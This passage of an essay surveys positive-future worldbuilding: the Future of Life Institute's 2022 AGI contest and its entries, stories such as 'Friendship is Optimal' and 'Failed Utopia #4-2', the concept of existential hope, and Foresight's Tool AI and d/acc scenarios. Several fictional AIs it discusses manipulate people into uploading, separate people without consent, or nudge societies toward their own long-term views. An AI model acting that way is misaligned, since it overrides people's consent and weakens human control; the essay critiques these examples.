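These questions became a practical dispute when the Future of Life Institute announced its 2022 contest, whose rules asked for a 2045 that had AGI but was still recognisable. The contest's harshest critic, a commenter called Czynski, cited "Eutopia is Scary" and argued that any truly good outcome must be frightening. Czynski said that by seeking out non-frightening futures to use in its messages, the institute was lying to the public and might end up lying to itself.

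Jackson Wagner, who later entered the contest and became a finalist, answered that if eutopia is really good, there must be some honest way to explain why. Otherwise its supporters would have three bad choices. They could keep quiet and take humanity there without asking, which he called silent elitism. They could make up a pleasant future as propaganda. Or they could describe the real future in all its horror, and people would demand to go somewhere else.

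Wagner compared describing a good future to explaining infinity. Nobody can picture infinity, but "the drops of water in the ocean" gives a better idea of it than "the apples in a bucket". He also imagined telling the American founders that people today sit in front of machines all day and eat packaged food from factories. Both statements are true, but together they would give the founders a false idea of whether life had improved. Wagner is right about this, and mentioning only the frightening parts of a good future misleads people as much as leaving them out.

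Czynski replied that silent elitism was roughly correct, except that no elite alive today would want eutopia either. Because moving there slowly over generations would have serious drawbacks, Czynski left the question of how to speed it up to superintelligences, or at least to much-enhanced humans. Czynski also denied that a good state must have an appealing description in present-day language. This seems true, since there may be goods that we lack the concepts for. But if nobody alive would approve of eutopia and nobody can explain what is good about it, people today can't tell it apart from the many bad futures that would frighten them just as much. People who have learned to expect good futures to horrify them have also lost their main reason to object to a bad one.

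Wagner's three choices leave out an honest fourth. A writer can say what would be good about a future, say which parts would upset readers, and argue that they would be wrong to be upset. Wagner comes close to this when he describes Yudkowsky's essay as a caveat to a mostly cheerful series. Some readers will reject the future anyway, and they may be right to, in which case the writer might learn from them.

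The sharper part of the complaint was about plausibility. Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that the contest would count as propaganda if its rules were unrealistic, but he suggested a way to satisfy them. An AGI with advanced technology could release it slowly because humans had asked it not to shock them, and let the old governments keep making decisions because people still wanted them to. Wagner thought this was one of the likelier ways to meet the rules. Czynski disagreed, arguing that a faster rival would build a second AGI and upset everything. The dispute had by then moved from whether depicting a gradual transition was dishonest to whether competition would allow one.

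### Four stories

Writers in this community have also put disturbing futures into fiction, where readers can see which part of a future upsets them.

Yudkowsky published "Failed Utopia #4-2" a few days after the weirdtopia essay. A married man wakes in a strange place with his old scars faded and a lost fingertip restored. A superintelligent AI has moved the men to one planet and the women to another, and has made each of them a new partner who suits them better than any human could. It expects them to be happy. Its maker gave it a long list of precautions, including that it must die once 90% of humanity wants it dead, and nearly that many already do. The title presents this world as a failure, though some commenters thought it sounded great. Others complained that the man misses his wife but no friends or colleagues, as if women mattered only as lovers. The AI may well be right that the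 grief will pass, but it still wronged people by taking them from their families without asking.

In Yudkowsky's novella "Three Worlds Collide", also from 2009, a human starship meets aliens who have abolished suffering and want to abolish it in humans too. In one of the two endings, the aliens change humanity. In the other, which Yudkowsky labels the true one, members of the crew blow up the star of an inhabited system to cut the aliens off, killing billions of people. Yudkowsky means readers to take their refusal seriously. The reversal test weakens their case, though, since they wouldn't want humans to feel more pain than they do, and the present amount isn't obviously best. Their better argument is that the aliens would impose the change on everyone at once.

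A more disturbing detail in the background of the same story is that humans have legalised rape, and the ship's captain thinks of the old law as quaint. An officer who remembers our time says that his generation nearly overthrew the government over the change, but he now believes they were too frightened by their own past to judge it. Yudkowsky seems to be asking readers to consider that their horror might be as outdated as Franklin's. This fails because he asserts that people have changed but never shows the change from the perspective of anyone who is raped. Readers therefore have good reason to think that their horror is a response to a real harm. The officer's account also counts against the idea that people become less disturbed when change is gradual, since he lived through every step and was still ready for a coup.

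"Friendship is Optimal" (2012), by a pseudonymous author called Iceman, is fan fiction about the cartoon *My Little Pony*. A games company builds an AI to run an online world and tells it to satisfy human values "through friendship and ponies". The AI needs people's consent to upload their minds, and it gets that consent by manipulating them. They then live as ponies and love their new lives. As the AI expands, it uses up the Earth and then other worlds, including some with inhabitants it doesn't recognise as human. Readers disagree about whether this is a utopia or a horror story, and the story supports both views.

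Reversing the question can help separate discomfort with the unfamiliar from other objections. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *Reversal test* mentions a similar approach to the "experience machine", a philosophical thought experiment about a machine that simulates any life a person likes. Most people say they wouldn't plug in, so the reversed question is whether they would unplug if they found out they had been inside all along. Someone who wouldn't become a pony now, but would stay one if born one, may object mainly to the unfamiliarity. This doesn't excuse the manipulation or the destruction of the other worlds.

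At the start of Richard Ngo's "The Gentle Romance," a man won't switch on the AI assistant in his new augmented-reality glasses because he hates the thought of something watching him. Later he turns it on, finds it useful, and gradually lets it into more of his life, until he has left his body behind. Nobody forces him, and he has a sensible reason for each change. If someone had offered him the end of the story on the day he bought the glasses, he would surely have refused it. Ngo doesn't tell readers whether to be glad for him, and those who aren't will have trouble identifying the step at which he should have stopped.

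## The 2022 worldbuilding contest and the futures it rewarded

In January 2022 the Future of Life Institute offered prizes for year-by-year accounts of how the whole world could reach a good 2045 with AGI. Ngo's "The Gentle Romance" also describes a series of small steps, but they lead one character to a strange life. Contestants had to supply a timetable, which the narrator of Bostrom's Letter does not, and the organisers had already fixed much of the future they could describe.

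The Future of Life Institute set seven ground rules:

- The year is 2045.
- AGI has existed for at least five years.
- AI is changing one industry after another, and other technologies are moving fast too.
- The United States, the European Union and China have kept a steady but uneasy balance of power.
- India, Africa and South America are rising quickly.
- Problems remain, but there have been no major wars or other global catastrophes.
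- The world is not a dystopia, and its future looks bright.

Each world also had to be plausible and "aspirational", meaning a place where people would like to live. Two of the organisers explained their choices in the podcast interview *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (Future of Life Institute, 2022). Yelizarova said that most people alive now could expect to see 2045, whereas a writer who picked a distant date could reinvent almost everything. Aguirre said they kept the three existing centres of power to give the exercise some grounding, which ruled out both a world government and a scatter of tiny states. They wanted AGI to be the one big change. Aguirre admitted "a little bit of tension" between a technology able to do most jobs, including intellectual ones, and a world otherwise much like ours, and he left the entrants to resolve it.

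### What entrants had to write

Each entry had four parts. The first was a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with two events and one figure (a rise in GDP, for example) for every year. The organisers disqualified anyone who covered fewer than ten years. The second part was two short stories, each about a day in someone's life in 2045. The third was a set of answers to fourteen prompts, most of them limited to 250 words. The fourth was an original piece of art, music or video. The parts had to agree with each other, so a writer who mentioned a new institution in a story was supposed to explain its origin elsewhere in the entry.

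The first prompt asked how people had kept AGI safe and under control. Others asked whether one AI system was much more powerful than the rest, how the world had avoided arms races and wars, and who held power in the United States, the EU and China. Entrants also had to say whether wealth was more or less equal than in 2022, using the Gini coefficient (a standard measure of inequality), and how long the richest 1% and the poorest 20% could expect to live. Two prompts asked which human rights people enjoyed more fully than in 2022 and which less fully, one for the United States and one for a country the entrant chose.

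Only the final prompt, on how people were finding fulfilment, touched on the problem that takes up most of *Deep Utopia*. The organisers were far more interested in how humanity would get through the first years of AGI than in what it would do afterwards.

Several people who liked the idea of entering objected to having to produce artwork. One was confident about writing but expected to be embarrassed by anything else, and another planned to keep adjusting prompts for an AI image generator until it produced something decent. Somebody suggested that the institute hire one illustrator for all the winning worlds. The organisers preferred entrants to form teams and designed the prizes to encourage this.

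The Future of Life Institute had four goals for the contest: to get people thinking more positively about the future, to find ideas for policy and new projects, to meet possible collaborators outside its usual circle, and to improve how it talked to the public about risk. It had some reason to expect policy ideas, because an earlier event had produced one. At its Augmented Intelligence Summit in 2019, 40 or 50 people role-played life in a future with ground rules similar to the contest's. They proposed AI assistants that would have a duty to act in their user's interest, as a doctor or lawyer does for a client, and would never secretly serve a company's interests. According to the institute's Anthony Aguirre, the idea led to two published papers.

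Aguirre thinks this happens because a concrete scene raises questions that an abstract discussion doesn't. A writer who puts a character in a self-driving car has to decide who owns it, what happens if the passenger has been drinking, and whether the car spies on them. His only evidence is one success that he took part in. Still, the question of whom an assistant works for would plausibly come up sooner in a role-play than in a discussion of AI and the economy.

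### Entrants, judges and money

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page, 144 teams took part, with 352 people from 44 countries. The judges chose 20 finalists, and the institute published their worlds. The public could then vote and comment, and the judges considered this feedback when ranking the finalists. There were 18 ranked prizes, so nearly every finalist could expect to win one. The organisers had planned to name the winners on 15 June, but announced them in the *FLI June 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022), dated 1 July.

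The prize money was advertised as "$100,000+" in the announcement and "up to $100,000" on the competition page, but the listed prizes add up to at most $70,000. First place paid $20,000, each of the two second places $10,000, each of the five third places $2,000 and each of the ten fourth places $1,000, for a total of $60,000. The judges could also award up to five extra prizes of $2,000 each for anything they particularly liked.

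The missing money was a bonus for teams. Aguirre explained that the organisers didn't want people to enter alone just to avoid splitting a prize, so they increased the prizes with team size, and a team of five received double. If teams of five had won every prize, the institute would have owed $140,000. The total therefore depended on the size of the winning teams, and press figures above $100,000 make sense as a maximum.

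Jackson Wagner, the finalist who had defended the contest against Czynski, gave a figure that fits this rule. His team of three won a second prize, and he put one person's share at about $5,000. That makes $15,000 for the team, halfway between the $10,000 for a single entrant and the $20,000 for a team of five. His wife also worked on the art, but he didn't list her as a fourth member because the couple would then have collected about $10,000. The first prize probably stayed at $20,000, since its winner worked alone.

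### A pill delivered by doves

That winner was Mako Yass, a programmer and game designer in Auckland with a degree in logic and computing. Yass called the world "Bridging Demonstration", and the institute presents it as "To Light". In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* interview about it, Yass and the host describe how daily life has changed by 2045. Drones shaped like doves hand out free sachets of Brightmoss, a living medicine that stays in the body, cures most diseases and greatly extends life. By 2037, the average user of virtual reality spends almost 90% of their waking hours in it. The headset has shrunk to an ordinary pair of glasses, and people mostly use it to be in the same room as someone far away.

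People can also go through "tempering", which moves a mind into a stronger and more flexible form. Yass left the process vague on purpose, because nobody today could know how it would work. Everyone receives an equal share of humanity's future resources. Some people have left for vast structures around the sun, where they practise esoteric arts to seek a more perfect peace.

A minority refuses all this and lives closer to nature with older technology. They call Brightmoss "Apophis". In a comment on the finalists, Yass added that people in these screenless communities believe the medicine comes from a flesh-eating fungus, a rumour from early analyses that scientists later debunked. Nobody forces them to take it, but they age and die, and everyone else keeps trying to change their minds.

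Yass centred the drama on the holdouts because they were the main problem left in the story's world. Orwell would have recognised the method, since readers see how good the new life is by watching people turn it down. The method also makes holdouts seem more common than they are. Yass conceded that very few people in the story's world live this way, and that the entry never made this clear.

Yass thinks most science fiction is wrong to show robots gradually improving at everyday tasks, and thinks it more likely that a system far beyond human ability will appear abruptly, about four years after self-driving cars. In Yass's scenario, the safety plan is for researchers to examine an AI's internals to find out what it really predicts will happen after its release. A frightening answer would persuade the world's governments to build a safe AI together. The governments form an alliance and succeed,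 and human and AI control eventually merge. Yass reasons that an AI with human interests at heart would immediately hand control back to people.

This only partly answers the question of who governs, because people want incompatible things and the AI would have to hand control to somebody in particular. Yass acknowledges this and says the mathematics of fair bargaining needs much more work. Yass also doesn't claim to know whether the equal shares of wealth would last if everyone had the best possible financial adviser, or would need constant redistribution.

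### One AI for everyone, or a thousand small experiments

The two worlds that shared second place differ on whether power should be centralized. Seven researchers from two centres at Cambridge University wrote one of them, "Core Central". The team's own summary, *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), calls it "Meraki". By 2045 in this world, AGI has existed for five years, the minimum the rules allowed. The largest supercomputer ever built lies underground in Marie Byrd Land, a part of Antarctica that no country claims. It runs Core Central, which directs a Core for each continent and region, and smaller ones for health, education, or a single person.

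John Burden, a member of the team, based the design on the octopus, which has much of its nervous system in its arms. Signals take time to cross the planet, and the delay would seem very long to a very fast mind, so the local Cores have to think independently. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* interview with Burden and his teammate Henry Shevlin, the host describes a busy, slightly chaotic daily life with robot butlers, anti-ageing drugs and artificial friends on Facebook. There are also tense standoffs between states armed with autonomous weapons.

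States still govern, but in bigger groups. The EU has become more of a federation, and South America and Africa have formed blocs that began with trade. Some governments adopt the Cores because they are useful, and others join after seeing the benefits. By the end of the timeline, the world is about to vote on forming a single government. Burden expects dictators and countries used to being powerful to lose out, while small countries might get a fairer hearing.

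Burden defends having just one AGI because two powerful systems, both meant to help humanity but in slightly different ways, might end up fighting, with people caught in the middle. He also accepts that centralisation could lead to totalitarianism, and hopes that humans and the AI will keep each other in check. It's hard to see how humans would keep the AI in check. When the host asked about countries with conflicting interests, Burden suggested that the system might do things that are unpopular at first but nudge society towards its longer-term view. By the time people voted on a world government, the AI that would help run it would have been influencing them for years.

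"Peace Through Prophecy", by Wagner, the writer Holly Oatley and the artist Diana Gurvich, describes a world that has many centres of power for most of its history. Wagner outlined that history in the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* episode on the entry. It begins with rapid growth, as governments and communities everywhere try out new institutions. The United States and China then nearly go to war because both have put AI systems they don't fully understand in charge of interpreting sensor data and dispatching forces, and each side's system reads the other's movements as the start of an invasion. The scare leads to a treaty that resembles the one on nuclear weapons but goes further. Countries pool their AI safety research and suppress dangerous work outside the project. AGI then develops under joint control.

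Daily life centres on small communities. People who share an interest can move to the same place and live under their own rules, in what Wagner calls affinity cities. His nearest real example is Próspera, a settlement in Honduras that is allowed to write its own business regulations. Under a system called liquid democracy, citizens can also lend their vote to someone they trust, who can pass it on.

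The prophecy in the title comes from prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen. Suppose a share pays $1 if a candidate wins and costs 40 cents, because traders think the chance is 40%. Someone who thinks the chance is 60% expects to gain 20 cents per share, so they buy, and the price rises towards their estimate. In this world, governments use such markets to predict a policy's effects before adopting it.

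The podcast's host doubted that a crowd would know the effects of an economic policy as well as it knows how it will vote. Wagner replied that a market differs from a poll because people who have built a careful model bet heavily and people with no opinion stay out. That helps if somebody has a good model, but it helps less with institutions nobody has tried. Wagner admits that his favourites are untried and have "a lot of kinks" to work out.

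### Nations without land, and strangers who may not be human

A team based in Kenya wrote "Digital Nations". Tracey Kamande runs a programme that teaches science to schoolchildren, Conrad Whitaker advises start-ups, and Dexter Findley works in humanitarian aid. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* (2023) episode about it, people in their world find belonging, and a voice in world affairs, in nations without territory. AIs called "digital persons" live among them. Humans raise these AIs in digital nurseries instead of training them on data, and most grow up fond of humanity, though the relationship is complicated. Some found their own nations, which humans can join.

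The route to AGI is unusual too. *FLI podcast series Imagine a World*, a finalist's guide to the episodes, explains that progress in large language models stalls and researchers succeed with algorithms that imitate the human brain more closely. So far, that progress has not stalled. The team's political predictions were closer to what happened. Within months of the contest, the Pacific state of Tuvalu announced that it would "go virtual" because rising seas threatened its islands. But Tuvalu was trying to save an existing nation, a smaller step than founding a new one among people who have never shared a country.

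Raising an AI like a child is an appealing answer to the prompt about safety because nobody has to write down in advance everything the AI should value, which parents can't do either. But children are born with human instincts, and some still turn out cruel. The team's digital persons would need to start with something similar to those instincts, and a good upbringing couldn't guarantee that they did.

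"Hall of Mirrors", which came third, is the gloomiest of the well-known entries. Wagner, in *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, summarises a world where people keep AGI at a distance while narrower AI systems remake everything else. Most people don't know or care about the difference. In the virtual world where they meet, they can't tell whether a stranger is human. They live in separate media bubbles, and inequality persists. The entry also includes a story and a piece of music about how it might feel to experience superhuman art.

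It is debatable whether this world meets the rule against dystopias. Its inhabitants are alive and entertained, and nobody is fighting a major war. But they no longer share a view of reality, so it's hard to see how they would notice if the people keeping AGI at a distance made a mistake.

In "Computing Counsel", another third-place world by a team of three, AI advisers help people make better decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* (2023) episode presents it as an answer to the fear that people will end up lonely, with only unfulfilling contact online, because technology in this world makes people feel more connected. The advisers do for an ordinary person roughly what prediction markets do for governments in "Peace Through Prophecy", but people could easily rely on them too much. Yudkowsky's rule that people should become more capable themselves, rather than rely on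 tools they don't understand, would be a good test for this world.

The other finalists varied widely. One team drew a four-page comic about a left-wing utopia that picks its rulers by lot and uses AI to talk with animals. The Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers, finished in the fourth-place group with a video in English and Spanish that received over 1,000 visits. Another finalist commented on Wagner's post, introducing themselves as a "symbiotic sentient lichen" and offering to colonise readers' lungs.

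### Would anything look familiar after five years of AGI?

Commenters argued about the ground rules more than anything else in the announcement. The first to object expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, and a technological singularity (change so fast that nobody can foresee what follows) at about the same time, which left no room for five years of familiar politics. Another liked using fiction to explore the future but thought that stories set in the contest's version of it would teach people false assumptions.

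One of the organisers replied that they had wanted a scenario that was "interesting" but "not too interesting", and added that people call it a singularity for a reason. They had kept the rest of the world much as it is to vary one thing at a time, and did not claim the result was the most likely future. The organiser also pointed to the forecasting site Metaculus, where users then gave about a 20% chance that takeoff would last more than five years.

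A 20% chance of a slow takeoff is enough to call it plausible, but slow takeoff is only one of the rules. If half of all slow takeoffs would leave great-power politics without an upset, the chance of both falls to 10%. Ruling out a major war lowers it again. One commenter thought an absence of power upsets was a bit implausible even without a singularity, and another disagreed if "implausible" meant less than 5%. So even some defenders of the rules were defending a fairly unlikely future. Their defence of the contest is still reasonable, because the institute had said from the start that worlds need not be probable, but readers of the winning entries could easily forget this.

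Another defence depends on what counts as AGI. On one well-known definition of a slow takeoff, the world economy doubles over eight years, growing by an average of about 9% a year, before it ever doubles in two. If growth reaches 9% halfway through the eight years, and the technology of that moment counts as AGI, then AGI exists for the remaining four years and for the two-year doubling that comes later. That makes at least six years before the wildest changes begin, and an entrant could set a story near the end of that period without breaking any rule.

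The arithmetic is right, and it deals with the objection about timing. Czynski answered that such growth would still seriously disrupt world politics. That seems likely, since countries whose economies took off first would soon be much stronger than their neighbours. Czynski also doubted that an economy with self-improving AI would take as long as eight years to double.

Czynski also argued that the rules forced entrants to accept Robin Hanson's view of AI, in which progress is slow, many groups borrow from one another, and the first AGI soon has plenty of equals. Czynski thought this unrealistic because most major advances up to then had come from a single company, DeepMind. Several companies now have models of similar strength, which weakens that point. But Czynski's other observation is still awkward for the organisers. When Hanson worked out the consequences of this view, the result was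 a world run by uploaded human minds, in which AGI doesn't transform much.

Kokotajlo's suggestion of an AGI that goes slowly at humans' request avoids most of these problems. Someone else responded to Czynski's worry about a faster rival by saying that a true AGI should be able to stop its rivals without much disruption. If so, the United States, the EU and China would keep their balance of power only because a far stronger AGI allowed it. Such a world follows the wording of the rules, but whoever wrote them was presumably hoping for governments that still had some real power.

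The critics doubted that the world would still be familiar after five years of AGI, but one writer of the prizewinning "Hall of Mirrors" thought 2040 was too soon for AGI to arrive safely. In the Future of Life Institute interview, this writer expects AGI to come much more slowly than in the story, and calls it "extremely contrived" for it to arrive even that fast and for people to handle it well enough to survive.

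Claims that nobody could meet the contest's rules helped prompt two of the three best-placed worlds. Yass entered mainly because of these claims, thinking that the critics had a good point but that their argument had gaps, and that a world built around those gaps would surprise people. Wagner wrote so many long comments defending the rules that he realised he could have completed an entry instead.

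### How the rules shaped the worlds

Karnofsky had complained that utopias sound dull and alien, and the rules worked against both faults. Entrants had to describe a world with an uneasy balance between the great powers and some remaining problems, fill a timeline with events, and say which human rights had got worse. The two stories came close to following Yudkowsky's first law, which is to picture a typical day for somebody already used to utopia. A thousand words about one person's day are difficult to write if nothing goes wrong and nobody wants anything.

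Working in teams also helped. The seven Cambridge authors had different ideas about what AI should be for, and they worked on separate parts that they then had to fit together. Shevlin thought this made their world more realistic, because it had no single story running through it and was very hard to sum up in a sentence. Several of its inhabitants' disputes seem to have begun as disputes between its authors. Such disagreement is a good answer to Karnofsky's other complaint, that utopias make everyone live in the same way.

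The early date and the surviving governments kept the worlds from becoming too strange, and so did the entry form. Entrants had to describe 2045 in terms of GDP, life expectancy, the Gini coefficient and the United Nations' list of human rights, which would have been hard for anyone who imagined a future where these no longer meant much. The public vote probably had the same effect, since people who read twenty worlds in a month are likely to favour the ones they can understand.

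The contest's requirements made the entries easier to read but less useful as evidence. Twenty finalists described a peaceful world with AGI because the rules required it, so their agreement is not evidence of whether such a world is likely, or even of whether they would have chosen it. Their explanations of how peace lasted are more informative because the organisers left that part open, though an entrant could still make the explanation too easy by assuming good luck.

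The rules also restricted states much more than people. Entrants had to keep China and the other great powers in balance, but they could change bodies and minds freely, and the judges gave first prize to a world with living medicine, uploaded minds and colonies around the sun. The Cambridge team put its vote on a world government at the very end of the timeline, so the great powers stay in balance for exactly as long as the organisers had asked.

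## Existential hope as a concept and as a programme

The Future of Life Institute let its contestants decide what made a future good. Seven years earlier, in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a four-page report from Bostrom's institute at Oxford, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) had tried to define what it means for the prospects of the whole future to improve. They arrived at existential hope while trying to fix the definition of existential risk.

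The simplest definition equates existential catastrophe with extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord test it on a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and watches everyone so closely that nobody can rebel. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano ruins agriculture and the last humans die. Under this definition only the eruption is an existential catastrophe, although the regime had already done most of the damage. Bostrom's definition also counts the takeover, because it includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. But if the regime leaves people a slight chance of escape and they do get free, the loss wasn't permanent, so the takeover no longer counts, although people had the same reasons to prevent it.

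Cotton-Barratt and Ord solve this problem by defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. The takeover counts as an existential catastrophe even if people later escape. If the last chance of escape disappears, that is a second catastrophe.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential eucatastrophe as an event that leaves much more expected value than there was before it. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. Existential hope is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe, just as existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe. The origin of life was probably a eucatastrophe, and the rise of intelligence may have been another. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023)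 adds the industrial revolution, and suggests the settlement of space and friendly advanced AI as possible future ones.

### How one event can raise the value of the future

Suppose the future can go only three ways, and the great powers unexpectedly sign an AI treaty that lets each check whether the others are complying. The values and probabilities below are invented.

| Future | Value | Probability before the treaty | Probability after |
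|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 100 | 10% | 40% |
| Stagnation | 10 | 60% | 40% |
| Extinction | 0 | 30% | 20% |
| Expected value | | 16 | 44 |

Before the treaty, flourishing contributes 10 to the expected value of the future and stagnation contributes 6, for a total of 16. Afterwards they contribute 40 and 4, for a total of 44. Greaves suggests that a eucatastrophe should add at least roughly as much expected value as the future already had. The treaty adds 28, so it qualifies. But the chance of flourishing is still below 50%, and humanity still has a one-in-five chance of dying out.

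A different event might remove the risk of extinction but lead to stagnation in every case where humanity would otherwise have died out. Flourishing would then have a probability of 10% and stagnation 90%, for an expected value of 19. With these numbers, making survival certain adds much less expected value than improving the odds of flourishing, which is what people mean when they say that avoiding catastrophe isn't enough.

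A eucatastrophe doesn't have to leave humanity better off than it was originally. If a dictatorship reduces the expected value of the future from 16 to 1 and then unexpectedly collapses, the collapse is a eucatastrophe even though it only returns the expected value to 16.

### What the definition leaves open

Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that "value" means whatever we care about and want in the world, so anyone can use the definition, but it can't settle an argument about which future to want. Someone who thinks a comfortable, stagnant world would be nearly as good as a flourishing one might give the stagnant world 90 points instead of 10. With the same probabilities, the treaty then raises expected value from 64 to 76, which is an improvement but too small to count as a eucatastrophe.

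Greaves describes moral disagreements that could change the scores this much. People who add up the well-being of everyone who will ever live tend to consider early extinction enormously bad because it prevents so many good lives. The implications are less clear for people who judge outcomes by how they affect particular individuals. Others think preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness, and they may not see a huge, mostly happy civilisation as a gain at all. A definition that leaves readers to settle these disagreements can't serve as a utopia.

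Interpreting the probabilities is also difficult. Cotton-Barratt and Ord mean objective probabilities, but Greaves leans towards probabilities that depend on the available evidence. Greaves imagines a dictatorship whose leaders have secretly used AI to make their rule permanent. If the public finds out, it will expect a much worse future, but the discovery didn't cause the damage. Likewise, if researchers learned that alignment had been easy all along, they would have reason to celebrate, but the discovery would be a eucatastrophe only if it led people to act differently. Greaves also notes that a tingle in someone's little finger might make them more pessimistic about humanity without being a catastrophe. By the same reasoning, a hopeful podcast doesn't improve the future just by cheering up its listeners.

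Raising hope is also hard to separate from reducing risk. Suppose the future would be worth 100 with safe AI and 10 without it. If safe AI already has a 95% chance, the expected value is 95.5. Success would add only 4.5 and failure would subtract 85.5, so safety work mainly reduces risk. If the chance is 5%, the expected value is 14.5. Success would then add 85.5 and failure would subtract only 4.5, so the same work mainly raises hope. Greaves shows that when the chance is between these extremes, one action usually does both.

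Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought some people were already working on existential hope by steering towards a world that is "robustly well-prepared" for whatever comes. A forum post, *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, tried to sort organisations by whether they reduce risk or raise hope. It put the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the first group and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in the second, but conceded that building a safe AI would raise hope too. Greaves finds the supposed link between preparation and eucatastrophe "obscure". That seems right, since preparing for future dangers is an indirect way of reducing risk.

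### An unfortunate word

In the comments on *Increasing existential hope as an effective cause*, one reader pointed out that "existential hope" sounds like the opposite of existential despair, not of existential risk. One of the paper's authors replied that they hadn't noticed this. The author explained that English has no word for the chance of something good, and that earlier drafts had used only "existential eucatastrophe", which most people would have taken for something bad. Other readers suggested "existential reward" and "existential opportunity". The author liked "existential dream" but objected that a dream can't increase or decrease.

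The confusion soon spread beyond the forum. Allison Duettmann, now president of the Foresight Institute, started the website existentialhope.com to collect work on positive futures. In Quartz's *“Existential Hope” is the website the world needs*, she described it as a move away from "existential angst", the contrast the commenter had worried about. She also wanted the site to give people things to do. The institute later rebuilt the site and, in *Re-launching Existentialhope.com*, promised a monthly "Hope Drop" with a podcast episode, digital artworks and bounties. It described the original site as a collection of "resources that inspire hope".

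### The 2023 workshop, the prize and the course

The institute held its Existential Hope Day in San Francisco on 27 February 2023. *Existential Hope Day 2023* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2023) describes the event's main aim as forming a clearer idea of what positive futures might look like. One speaker, Tushant Jha of the Future of Humanity Institute, took up the question left open by the 2015 definition by asking what economies are trying to maximise. Jha compared well-being, the satisfaction of people's preferences and their ability to live in ways they value.

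The participants then wrote six short scenarios in groups. In one, people live in spaceships with fish ponds and play sports in zero gravity. In another, called "Flying Cows", old but healthy people ride flying electric bicycles over the countryside among drone birds. In a third, AI mediates between communities in a "Paretotopia", a world where everyone benefits. Most of the scenarios describe a pleasant place but say little about how to reach it.

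Only "Good Singularity" lists signs of progress to look for after ten years, including fewer wars, higher approval ratings for Congress and "windfall trusts". People could check the approval ratings, but these might rise for reasons unrelated to AI. The scenario also relies on a "true truth system" that makes every part of society transparent and accountable, but it doesn't explain how that system would work.

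Foresight's own worldbuilding challenge was set in 2045, like the Future of Life Institute's contest. "Cities of Orare" won first prize. Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Worldbuilding* describes its future, in which AI-powered prediction markets called Orare spread across Africa and then the world. They improve policy and the distribution of wealth, and bring big gains in health. A second Foresight Institute episode describes the runner-up, "Rising Choir", in which a system called V.O.I.C.E. lets far more people take part in democratic decisions, every household has a humanoid robot, and solar power and better batteries have made energy abundant.

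Both winning teams relied on better ways for large groups to make decisions, as "Peace Through Prophecy" had in the earlier contest. This avoids choosing a final utopia, since people with better institutions can choose for themselves. But a prediction market can only estimate whether a policy will have a given effect, so people still have to vote on which effects they want.

In 2025 Foresight turned worldbuilding into a free, self-paced online course. Learners design a scenario for 2035, ten years earlier than the contest worlds, and practise backcasting, or working back to the present from the future they want. In *elteerkers's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, elte announced the course as an entry point for newcomers without a technical background, and acknowledged that it probably didn't introduce new concepts to readers already worried about AI. Future of Life Institute's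 *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* lists the course among the institute's own projects.

A learner who wanted the world of "Cities of Orare", for example, might decide that many cities will copy the markets only after one city has used them successfully. That city would first need legal permission and a decision small enough to risk, such as the route of a bus line, which gives the learner something to propose to a real council. Backcasting exposes steps that a description of the finished world can leave out, but it doesn't show whether the council will agree or whether a market that works for bus routes would work for tax policy.

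### Tool AI and d/acc

The Foresight Institute's most detailed work under the name "existential hope" is *AI Pathways*, a pair of scenarios that Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote from expert interviews and several rounds of feedback. When the institute announced them in August 2025, it complained that debate about AI concentrates on a few futures, usually ones with AGI, short timelines or centralised control. Petrini and Erkers chose two alternatives that people often mention but rarely work out. Both scenarios run to 2035, and the institute describes them in a shorter notice as starting points for criticism, "not predictions or endorsements".

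In the Tool AI scenario, people get many of the benefits they expect from AGI without building it, by scaling up powerful systems that assist people and have little ability to act alone. Anthony Aguirre, who helped run the 2022 contest, contributed to this scenario and defends the idea in his essay *Keep The Future Human*. He worries about AI that is autonomous, general and highly capable at once. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but can't do much else, and a small language model is general but neither autonomous nor very capable. He argues that tools of various kinds could provide almost everything humanity wants.

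This future depends on developers choosing to stop short of AGI, and they have strong reasons not to. A company that sells an assistant could make more money by selling a replacement for the person it assists. The launch post says Foresight asked Aguirre to test the scenario against such problems, including incentives and legal liability. Liability might help, since a firm that had to pay for any harm an autonomous system caused would have a reason to keep a human in charge. It would help less against a government that wanted AGI for its army. Aguirre argues that turning away from AGI needn't weaken national security, but he treats the concentration of power as a concern and asks whether people can limit it without making AI less safe.

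The other scenario is named after d/acc, the philosophy of Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) explains that the "d" stands for several words, including decentralised, democratic and defensive, and "acc" for acceleration. He wants technology to advance quickly, but with people favouring inventions that help them defend themselves over those that help them do harm. He fears that badly built superintelligence could kill everyone or permanently end human control. In Petrini and Erkers's version, people coordinate from the bottom up, using privacy-protecting infrastructure and systems that can survive an attack. The launch post concedes that d/acc had often stayed abstract, partly because its supporters want many different approaches.

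Decentralisation makes it harder for one company or government to seize control, but also harder to stop a reckless group. Some defensive tools also help attackers, such as programs that find flaws in software. The Tool AI scenario has the opposite weakness, because whoever checks that nobody is building AGI becomes powerful. Erkers discussed the trade-offs of decentralisation, and ways of combining the two pathways, in the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI* (2025). Combining them is appealing because d/acc could spread the tools widely, but a central authority would still have to enforce the limit on AGI.

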